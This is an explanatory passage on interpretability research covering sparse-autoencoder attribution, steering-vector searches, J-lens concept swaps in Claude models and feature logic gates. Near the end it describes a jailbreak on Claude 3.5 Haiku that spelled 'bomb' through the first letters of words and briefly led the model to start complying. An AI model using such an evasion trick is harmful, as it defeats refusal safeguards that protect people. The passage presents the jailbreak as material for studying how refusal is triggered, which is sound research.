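A feature's margin is the distance its score must move, with the other scores held still, before its selection changes. If θ_k is the kth largest score and θ_(k+1) is the next one down, the margin is

μ_j = p_j − max(θ_(k+1), 0) for an active feature

μ_j = p_j − max(θ_k, 0) for an inactive feature

An active feature has a positive margin and an inactive feature has a negative one. Here is an invented example with four features and k = 2:

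| Feature | Score before | Margin | Predicted change | Score after | Standard prediction | Margin prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| C | 2.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| D | 0.3 | −2.2 | +0.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

C overtakes B and replaces it. Their scores change by only 0.1, but C's coefficient jumps from 0 to 2.5 and B's falls from 2.5 to 0. Li proved that the margin prediction is exact if the network between the two SAEs responds linearly to the ablation. In that case, the standard prediction in this example has an error 98% as large as the actual change, so it is hardly better than predicting no change.

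Such replacements are common. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for the small models Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, zeroing one feature changed which features the next layer selected in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. On one Pythia-70M pair, the median error as a fraction of the true change's size was 0.739 for the standard graph and 0.121 for the margin graph.

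The margin graph also predicts well which inactive features will come on. Between 80% and 90% of the features it predicted would come on did so, and it identified 82% to 92% of those that came on. The prediction needs both a feature's distance from the cutoff and its predicted rise. On the same Pythia-70M pair, a shortlist of the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time. A shortlist of those with the largest predicted rise was almost never right, because most of them start too far below the cutoff, like D in the table.

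Even so, the margin graph predicted the model's behavior less accurately than the standard graph. Li wrote each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they predicted the change in its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error was 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.146 for the standard graph, while predicting no change gave 0.237. When one feature replaces another at the cutoff, the SAE's reconstruction changes a lot even if the network's activation barely changes. In the real network, the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test kept that part fixed.

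The margin graph took 10.3 milliseconds for 48 interventions on an A100 graphics processor, while rerunning the model took 2.93, so rerunning is better for anyone who only wants the changed coefficients. When Li zeroed all 16 active features at once, the margin graph's error rose to 0.670, slightly above the standard graph's 0.631.

Little of this applies to ReLU dictionaries, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero. On a ReLU pair for a version of Pythia-70M, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change, and the standard graph's error was already just 0.075. A JumpReLU coefficient jumps at its threshold, but JumpReLU features don't compete for a fixed number of places. Li extended the margin prediction to JumpReLU but did not measure it there.

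So in a TopK dictionary, a feature can be "one ablation away" because the ablation either raises the feature's own score or lowers a competitor's score and frees a place. In the example above, C would have come on with its score still at 2.4 if B's had fallen to 2.3. In that case, nothing in the network would have been suppressing C. A feature should count as suppressed only if its own score also rises clearly when the suspected suppressor is ablated.

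### Similar labels, different effects

A shortlist usually contains several features with nearly the same label. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example from a prompt that asks for the color of grass in one word. Two of the active features, Feature A and Feature B, looked like "green" features. Both were most active on code that mentions green, directly promoted green-related words, and sat in similar middle layers. Inhibiting Feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting Feature A did nothing.

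Feature A connects to later features for hexadecimal color codes, the strings of digits that specify colors on web pages, while Feature B connects to features for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". This suggested that Feature A should matter when the model is asked for a color's hex code. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

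Finding these connections takes more than reading off the weights. The direct weight V_ij between two features is the inner product of what feature i writes and what feature j reads, and with millions of features sharing one residual stream, many large weights join features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight each connection by how the two features behave on real text. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

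TWERA_ij = V_ij · E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

TWERA averages over a large sample of text, so a feature can have a list of downstream connections even if it is inactive on the current prompt. That makes TWERA more useful than an attribution graph for choosing which inactive feature to switch on. However, it can miss the strongest suppression. If feature i suppresses feature j so well that the two are never active together, E[a_i a_j] is zero and the connection disappears from the list.

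Goel and colleagues tested whether downstream connections help on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored the position of the right one as

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
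|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it, but these texts were barely better than guessing. Downstream connections helped, but only improved the average place in a group of four candidates from about 2.4 to about 2.1. Goel and colleagues call this work preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. The researchers also tested inhibiting features that were already active. There is less evidence about switching on inactive ones, although the same post describes a case with "desperation" features in which downstream connections pointed to the right candidate.

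A larger comparison supports this. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected features by a coefficient estimated from their activations, then steered with them. In four settings, the median coefficient was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering, and the coefficient had the wrong sign for 21% to 50% of the pairs tested. The sign of the study's attribution score was much more reliable, matching the sign of the measured effect for all 380 pairs selected by the coefficient when steering at two standard deviations, and for 379 at ten.

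### Features that detect and features that drive

Part of the explanation is that an SAE feature has two vectors, an encoder and a decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. A label based on activating texts describes what the encoder detects, but switching the feature on adds the decoder vector.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles in Gemma-2. For each feature, they applied the logit lens to the decoder vector and kept the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered strongly with the feature. Of the 20 tokens, they took the one that the model now ranked highest and computed

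P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P after steering minus P before.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reverses. A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering produced "school school school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Some features with two high scores promoted a word that often accompanies their label, such as one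 whose top token was "contact" and which made the model write "lenses".

Discarding features with low output scores improved steering. On an existing test set, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The "2–3x" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to lower scores that an earlier benchmark reported for SAEs, so it overstates the filter's own effect.

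But a high output score is the wrong criterion for mapping reasoning. In the web-spinning example, the useful "ant" feature leads the model to answer "6", whereas an output feature for "ant" would lead it to answer "ant". Features in the middle layers, where intermediate concepts are most likely to be, scored low on both measures, so filtering by output score would discard most of them. A better test for these features is which later features they connect to.

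How easily a feature steers is not a reliable guide to its purity. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the geometry of the decoder predicts, before any steering, how strong a push a feature needs. A feature with many close neighbours needs a weaker push than an isolated one, because pushing along its direction also activates neighbours that have the same effect. A researcher who keeps only the candidates that work at low strength may therefore be selecting those that switch on several features at once.

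### Searching for directions by their effect

All these methods choose from a dictionary or from contrasts that somebody thought of. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, instead searched for any direction that makes a large difference. Their method, MELBO, adds a vector v to an early layer and adjusts it by gradient ascent to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, it maximises

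‖F(h + v) − F(h)‖ subject to ‖v‖ = R

where F maps the early layer's activations to the later layer's and R fixes the size of the push. The reasoning is that a direction with an unusually large effect for its size must be one that the network uses. Random vectors of the same size mostly led to rephrasings of the original answer, when they changed anything.

Most of the directions that the search finds are also uninteresting, but one, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made the small base model Qwen-1.8B work step by step instead of guessing. The model's accuracy on similar problems rose from 11% to 63%.

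*Power Steering*, a blog post of 2026, replaces the gradient ascent with a linear approximation. For a small push, the later layer changes by Jv, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers on this prompt. The unit vector that maximises ‖Jv‖ is J's top right singular vector, and a researcher can find it without ever writing out J, by starting from a random v and repeating

v ← JᵀJv / ‖JᵀJv‖

until it settles. A variant finds a dozen directions in about 15 passes through the model, cheap enough to try every pair of layers. Unlike the J-lens, the method does not average over other passages, since the search is for whatever matters on this input.

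On the base model Qwen3-1.7B, the best direction from 378 pairs of layers raised accuracy on problems like "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" from 6% to 90%. The model could already multiply, getting 97.5% of direct multiplications right, so the direction probably helped with the unfamiliar format. On hard word problems, the same direction lowered accuracy from 79% to 68%.

*Power Steering* also includes a check that would be useful in other searches. A search for large effects could easily find a dormant pathway, so the post measured how active the direction was without steering. On the arithmetic prompts, the model's activity along it was 3.68 times that along a random direction, compared with 0.60 times on word problems without maths. Another direction from the same pair of layers, which did not help, was at 0.34 times on the arithmetic prompts. This suggests that the useful direction is related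 to arithmetic even without steering. It also means that the experiment amplified a direction that was already partly active, rather than switching on a feature with a coefficient of zero.

The linear shortcut seems to work almost as well as MELBO. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared the two methods with differences of means on seven evaluations of Qwen3-14B. Both steered more strongly than the differences of means. MELBO had a modest advantage over the shortcut in generated text but required much more computation. *An exploration of the J lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian between a layer and the model's output, which ranks directions by their effect on the next token. This ranking would favour output features over intermediate steps.

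Searches of this kind usually force each new direction to be at right angles to the previous ones in the hope of finding different behaviours, but this may not produce them. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* started from one MELBO vector that made a model write code and generated more than 800 others at right angles to it that did much the same. If hundreds of unrelated directions produce one behaviour, finding one of them is poor evidence that the network represents the behaviour along it. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a set of directions for a robot's control network to cause different changes in its predictions, without relying on angles, then measures how far each one shifts the predicted endpoint of the robot's movement.

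Not every change in behaviour corresponds to a direction. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* trained 20 small modifications to the weights of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each meant to produce new behaviour, and only five matched an interpretable direction. When a search does yield a direction, a researcher still has to work out what it represents. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* tried to rebuild a MELBO direction for the model Phi-3 Mini from two SAE features. The original direction made the model begin its answers to a multiplication problem with an asterisk. Steering with one feature had no interesting effect, and steering with the other turned unrelated instructions into arithmetic problems.

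## What does swapping an intermediate concept show about multi-step reasoning?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have worked out "spider" before completing the web-spinning prompt with "8", or it may have learned that "legs" and "webs" tend to go with "8" and answered without that step. Finding "spider" inside the network doesn't show which happened, because the network might represent the animal without using it to answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which follows a game without affecting it.

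Swapping the animal can show whether the network uses it to reach the answer. If a later step takes the animal as input, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from "8" to "6", and it did. If the network never used the animal, the answer should stay at "8". This is a stricter test than deleting "spider", because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "8" but few would make it answer "6".

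### The first swaps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran early versions of this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One used the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They left the features for the capital alone, so this is better evidence of an intermediate step than some of Birardi and Paulo's swaps, which promoted the capital directly. However, the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

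In another test, on rhyme, the model usually followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there led to a line ending in "habit", and also switching on features for "green" led to one ending in "green". These case studies show that the model can plan and reason in steps, but they don't measure how often it does.

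### From features to words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on newer Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, using J-lens vectors in place of features. For each prompt, they first checked that the lens showed the intermediate concept in the middle layers. Then they swapped its coordinate with that of an alternative, such as "ant" for "spider", at every token position.

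The rhyme experiment began with "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." After a swap from "fight" to "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", which suggests that the model was planning the line around "light". A vector that only made the model more likely to say "light" might have produced "the coming light".

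A third prompt was a request in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The model answered with the Chinese word for "big", but the lens also showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in its middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". The lens showed the word "Chinese" too, so the model may work out the meaning in a form close to English and choose the language separately.

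In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said that the latest outcome had made the model either happy or sad, told it to consider repeating or switching its choice, and asked for a single letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" at the end of the "happy" prompt and words such as "switch" at the end of the "sad" prompt. Swapping the two sets of words reversed the answer on both prompts. This result is hard to explain as a push towards a particular output, because "switch" has no general connection with the letter B.

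Gurnee and colleagues tested how often such swaps work on 50 two-hop prompts, which are questions that need one fact to reach another. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer on 54% of the prompts for Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens and tuned-lens directions worked substantially less often in all three models.

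A failed swap is harder to interpret than a successful one, because it could mean that the model took a shortcut or just that the J-lens vector poorly matches the model's own representation. Words longer than one token are an obvious source of mismatch. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, for example, that a reading of "photo" could stand for photoperiodism or for several other words.

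The template lens avoids this problem because it has vectors for whole words. When the researchers used it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven on a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the answer changed from Russian to German. Swapping only the first tokens of the two names with the J-lens did not work. Across 112 swaps, the J-lens did much worse when the concept was several tokens long, while the template lens did about equally well at every length.

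But word length can't explain the failures on the 50 prompts, where every intermediate is a single token. Part of the problem may be that the J-lens averages over everything the model might output later, and so mixes words the model is about to output with concepts it is using. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, separate the two mathematically and report that their modified lens reads out the correct intermediate concepts significantly better.

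### Does "ant" already contain "6"?

The J-lens vector for "ant" may still contain a trace of "6" after averaging over contexts, and that trace could change the answer by itself.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also swapping the answers directly, for instance "8" for "6", over different ranges of layers. If the "ant" vector worked through a hidden "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. At those earlier layers, the model was already using the animal but could not yet use the number. The comparison covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it cannot rule out a leaked answer in every case, but it makes leakage a poor general explanation.

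A further control builds the vectors without the J-lens. To get a vector for China, the researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts that hint at China in different ways and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Because the questions differ, no single answer should dominate the result. They split each vector into a J-space part, built from at most 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held only about 10–15% of the variance. They then ran swaps with each part on 90 two-hop prompts:

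| What the researchers swapped | Answers that followed the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

Swapping the remainder changes the answer mostly because later layers often rewrite the new concept into the J-space. When the researchers prevent this (last row), the swap has little effect, although the remainder makes up most of the vector.

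We would expect the J-space to have some advantage, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the output. But the lens selects the "China" direction for making the model output "China", and here that direction makes it output "Beijing". The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model uses the country as an intermediate step in answering these questions. It also shows that a component's share of an activation is a poor guide to how much the component matters.

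### Following a sum through the layers

Questions with two intermediate steps allow a more demanding test, because the steps have to come in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. In the J-lens, 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 followed at about 79%, and 49 came first only in the last few layers.

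They then checked these depths with a difference of means, which doesn't depend on the lens. To replace 21 with another value, they took the mean activation for sums whose first step gave that value, subtracted the mean for sums whose first step gave 21, and added the difference at a single layer. Replacing 21 changed the answer at around 71% of the depth. It had no effect much earlier, and none much later because the model had already doubled 21. Replacing 42 worked at around 79%, and replacing 49 worked only near the end.

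For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers also drew an attribution graph with J-lens vectors as its nodes. It showed 21, 42 and 49 in order, along with a node for "doubled" that fed into 42. The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into one operation. The link from "doubled" to 42 was fairly weak, so the graph alone would be thin evidence for this, but swaps supported it:

| Swap | Answer if later steps use the new value | Result |
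|---|---|---|
| 21 to 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 becomes the top answer |
| 42 to 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 becomes the top answer |
| 7 to another number | 42 plus that number | The new answer becomes much more likely, but 49 stays first |
| 4 or 17 to another number | Depends on the number | Almost no effect |

The first two rows are the study's strongest evidence that the model uses its intermediate results to compute the answer. Both swaps replace an intermediate result with 63, but the answers differ because the remaining steps differ. If the vector for 63 simply made one particular answer more likely, it should have pushed the model toward the same answer both times.

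The last row shows a limit of the map. The lens shows 21 only once the model has finished the first addition, and swapping the numbers being added has no effect. The researchers conclude that this addition happens outside the J-space. Most of the influence in the graph passes through parts of the activations that have no label. The labels are also somewhat arbitrary, because a search chooses them layer by layer and can pick a close but wrong label while a concept is still forming. For example, the node for 21 also includes readings of 26 and 29.

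### One concept, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and made the same swap of "France" for "China" each time. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic reasons that all four questions must draw on one shared representation, because if each had its own copy, a single edit could not have changed more than one answer. The experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the later steps use the same direction but not necessarily at the same token position or layer, because the researchers made the swap at every position and over a band of layers.

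The result was much less uniform across subjects. The full test covered sixteen functions, four each for countries, months, animals and number words, with twelve swaps per function. The 76 successes out of 192 mentioned earlier were very unevenly spread:

- Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 swaps.
- Months succeeded some of the time.
- Animals rarely succeeded.
- Number words failed in all 48.

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down its list. Doubling the strength raised the number of successes to 101, which suggests that many of the failed swaps had pushed in the right direction but not far enough.

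Swaps worked best when the lens already showed the original concept strongly, partly because the method can only turn a faint "three" into a faint "five". The swaps of number words may therefore have failed either because the model handles small whole numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them along directions that the vectors for number words miss. Swaps of 21 and 42 succeeded, so the problem does not extend to all numbers.

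The network's weights also fit the idea of a shared format. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, and a small group of attention heads copies these vectors between positions. For this reason the researchers call the J-space a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

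### When the answer ignores the swap

The lens can show a concept that the current task doesn't use. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model eight short passages, each in a recognisable language, with several tasks for each passage. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The researchers then swapped the language concept, for example from Spanish to French.

After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in. Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. Answers of this kind matched the swapped-in language almost every time. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and when the researchers inserted a French sentence and asked whether the passage changed language, it detected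 the change.

The researchers describe continuing a text as automatic and answering questions about it as flexible. Their result shows clearly that you can't tell from reading "Spanish" in the lens whether the model is using it there. The result is weaker evidence about how the model continues the passage, because they swapped the concept on the question's tokens but not on the passage's, so the model could still have identified the language from the passage.

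The model can also use information that the lens doesn't show. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to keep track of how many characters the current line contains. In an example with lines of about 46 characters, the model broke its own lines at roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long the line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When it was asked what letter that number starts with, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer, "F", isn't a number.

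The researchers then applied a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties. The stated length became 65 and the letter became "S", but the line breaks stayed where they were. They found the same pattern across eleven passages. Here too, the swap has almost nothing to exchange if no count is present along the J-lens directions. The unchanged line breaks show that the model's running count lies somewhere else, and a swap made there might well move the line breaks.

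The same fact can be inside or outside the J-space depending on the question, and how the model uses it can also depend on the layer. One prompt described a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked the model to name either the country or a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers barely affected the first task, but in the second it made the model about five times as likely to say "France" by mistake. Removing it from the late layers made "France" less likely in both tasks. The model apparently uses the early representation to avoid the word and the late one to say it, so a swap across all these layers would mix the two effects.

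### Removing the J-space

A swap tests one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues tested how much of the model's processing depends on the J-space in general by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token position, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They kept the directions for any words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply deleting the answer.

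Sonnet 4.5 normally gets almost all of the two-hop questions right, but its accuracy fell to near zero when the J-space was removed across the widest band. The removal disturbed the model's predictions much less on ordinary documents. Where it did matter, the model had usually needed to infer something about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space, its continuation was still fluent but more generic.

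The researchers also tried fourteen tasks. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment or grammar of a sentence, picking the odd one out and finding an answer in a passage. It fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, on summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions.

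This fits somewhat awkwardly with the distinction between automatic and flexible tasks, because answering a trivia question often takes a single act of recall, which the researchers elsewhere count as automatic. Most of the tasks the model could still do well involve choosing from a few options or copying a phrase, while those it did worse on require it to produce words that aren't in the prompt. Removing directions that stand for words might hurt performance on those tasks for that reason alone, even when the directions for the most likely next tokens are left in place. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

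School maths problems give a cleaner comparison because only the form of the answer changes. The removal did substantially less damage when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer immediately. This is expected if the J-space holds intermediate results, because the written steps can hold them instead.

Another test, which came out of discussions with two outside neuroscientists, uses sequences in which the first word determines the last. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

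### Objections, and an attempt at replication

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) collects responses to the study that Anthropic invited from several outside experts. Two of them, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, suggested the gap experiment and helped develop the workspace theory. They call the study a landmark but list several differences from the brain. A transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain, and the J-space seems to hold about 25 concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items. They suspect that 25 is too high because several words often describe a single idea. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only one or two of the words were present at any one layer.

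Patrick Butlin and three fellow researchers on AI consciousness raise an objection that matters more for mapping. They accept that some of the model's representations are available for both reporting and reasoning, but they are less sure that these form a single system. Some might be available because they are useful for arithmetic and others because they are useful for fiction, with separate mechanisms behind each. The strong connections of J-lens vectors do not rule this out, because a method that selects directions with a large effect on the output will tend to find well-connected ones. If the mechanisms are separate, a result about countries may be little evidence about months or numbers. The uneven success rates across subjects are compatible with that.

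Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, proposes a different explanation for the two-hop swaps. Given the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might add something like "Frenchness" to "capital city" and get "Paris" without going through "France". Replacing "France" with "China" would still change the answer, because it would also change the Frenchness. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for Claude. If it were true, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well in the middle layers, but swapping the intermediate concept worked better there. He also finds the arithmetic result convincing, since the difference of means picked out the same layers as the lens. He is more doubtful about the translation result, because the English and Chinese words for "big" may have similar vectors, and English words may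 rank highly just because their vectors are longer.

Nanda and two of his students also tried to replicate the study on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens averaged over 25 passages. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always did better |
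| Rhyme planning | Did not replicate |
| Arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The two-hop result is the opposite of Claude's. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and involved pairs like France and Paris that are related in the simple additive way he describes. He attributes the rhyme and arithmetic failures to possible mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model. Both explanations are plausible, and he still considers the study's core claims replicated. But the rhyme, arithmetic and two-hop experiments are the most relevant to multi-step reasoning, and the evidence for those still comes mainly from Claude. Anyone repeating the two-hop test on another model should swap the answer as well as the intermediate concept, because without that comparison Qwen's result would have looked like a modest success.

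Nanda and his students also made a new finding in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed tokens that mean "what does this mean" or "this sentence". The model normally recognises "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a pun, but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. If this result is confirmed, the lens can sometimes show which operation a model is carrying out, as it seemed to do with "doubled", and not just the values it is working with. The finding is preliminary because removing the tokens did very little, steering at any single position did not work, and the researchers used the strongest steering that kept the text coherent.

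## Which logical relations between features can be recovered?

Replacing "spider" with "ant" shows that a later step uses the animal, but not how that step combines the animal with the question about legs. A later feature may need two earlier features at once, need only one of them, or be active by default until something suppresses it. To find out which, a researcher can switch the earlier features on and off, singly and in pairs, and record what the later feature does. The results form a truth table, like those used in logic to define "and" and "or".

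### Three small units

Suppose that the earlier features a, b and k can each be 0 or 1. Three ReLU units then behave like simple logic gates:

AND: ReLU(a + b − 1.5)

OR: ReLU(a + b − 0.5)

Default: ReLU(1 − 2k)

| a | b | AND unit | OR unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The default unit is 1 when k is 0, and 0 when k is 1.

Changing one feature at a time can miss an AND or OR gate. If a researcher starts with a and b both off and switches one on, the AND unit stays at zero. If she starts with both on and switches one off, the OR unit stays active. In either case, she may wrongly conclude that neither feature matters to the unit. Changing both features together would show that they do.

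The default unit causes a different problem. When it is active, the reason is that k is off, so no active feature explains its activity. When k is on, the unit is at zero, so an attribution graph leaves out both the unit and its link from k.

A single ReLU unit can't represent every truth table. Its score p, before the ReLU, is a weighted sum plus a constant, so

p(1,0) + p(0,1) = p(0,0) + p(1,1)

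If a unit's score is positive when only a is active and when only b is active, it must also be positive in at least one of the other two cases, when both are active or when neither is. A single unit therefore cannot be active only when exactly one of a and b is. If a later feature behaves this way, the network must compute an intermediate step, and a map that links a and b directly to that feature is missing that step.

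### Sufficiency and necessity

Activation patching can run in two directions, which correspond to the two starting points above. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour being studied, with a corrupted prompt, which does not. Denoising copies a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the clean value was necessary. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes noising as starting with every input to a gate at 1, and denoising as starting with them all at 0.

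For strict gates, whose output is always 0 or 1, and for a plain sum, the changes in output are:

| Relation | Switching on a, b, or both | Switching off a, b, or both |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| OR | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Sum | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. The corrupted prompt contains random words instead. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the neuron without "Peace". Restoring the neuron works because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. A late feature can therefore be enough to produce an answer while revealing little about how the model reached it.

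Switching on an inactive feature tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect when many other features are already active on a real prompt. Each test fills in one row of the truth table, and the prompt determines which row.

A jailbreak that Lindsey and colleagues tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests what an AND relation looks like. The prompt spelled "bomb" with the first letters of four words and asked how to make one. The model wrote out the word and started to comply before it refused. Features for bombs and for how-to requests were active at the word "bomb", but they mostly failed to activate the features for harmful requests. The researchers switched on a "make a bomb" feature at that word, at ten times the activation it had later in the answer. The harmful-request features came on, and the model could refuse at once. Switching on features for "bomb" in general did not make refusal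 the most likely outcome at any strength tried, though it raised the probability of refusal from negligible to 6%.

We would expect this if the refusal requires both the bomb and the request to make it. Testing a range of strengths makes the comparison fairer, but it covers only one prompt, and the successful push was strong.

### A default that familiar names suppress

The best-studied default is the group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks for a one-word answer to which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises that it has no record of him. When given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it completes it with "pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training a model to continue text leads it to guess, and that later training added a mechanism to stop this.

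In the attribution graph, features that respond to the chat format directly activate the "can't answer" features, whatever the question. Features for unfamiliar names add to this activation, and they too seem to be on by default when a name appears. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress both the unfamiliar-name features and the "can't answer" features.

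A toy unit makes the logic easier to follow. Let u be 1 if the unfamiliar-name features are on, and let k be 1 if the known-answer features are on. With invented weights, the "can't answer" activity is

ReLU(1 + u − 2k)

where the 1 comes from the chat format. The interventions on the real model went as follows:

| Name in the prompt | Intervention | Toy unit | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
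| Batkin | None | 2 | Apologised |
| Batkin | Known-answer features on | 0 | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | None | 0 | Answered "Basketball" |
| Jordan | Known-answer features off | 1 | Sometimes answered "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan | Unfamiliar-name features on | 0 | Did not refuse |

The last result surprised the researchers, who had expected a refusal. The toy unit suggests one explanation: the Jordan features may still have been on and suppressing "can't answer". But the toy unit's weights are invented, so its match with the result is weak evidence. The interventions also had to be unusually strong, so the circuit is probably incomplete. Switching off the Jordan features while switching on the unfamiliar-name features would help test the explanation. If the Jordan features blocked the refusal, making both changes should produce a much clearer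 refusal than either change alone.

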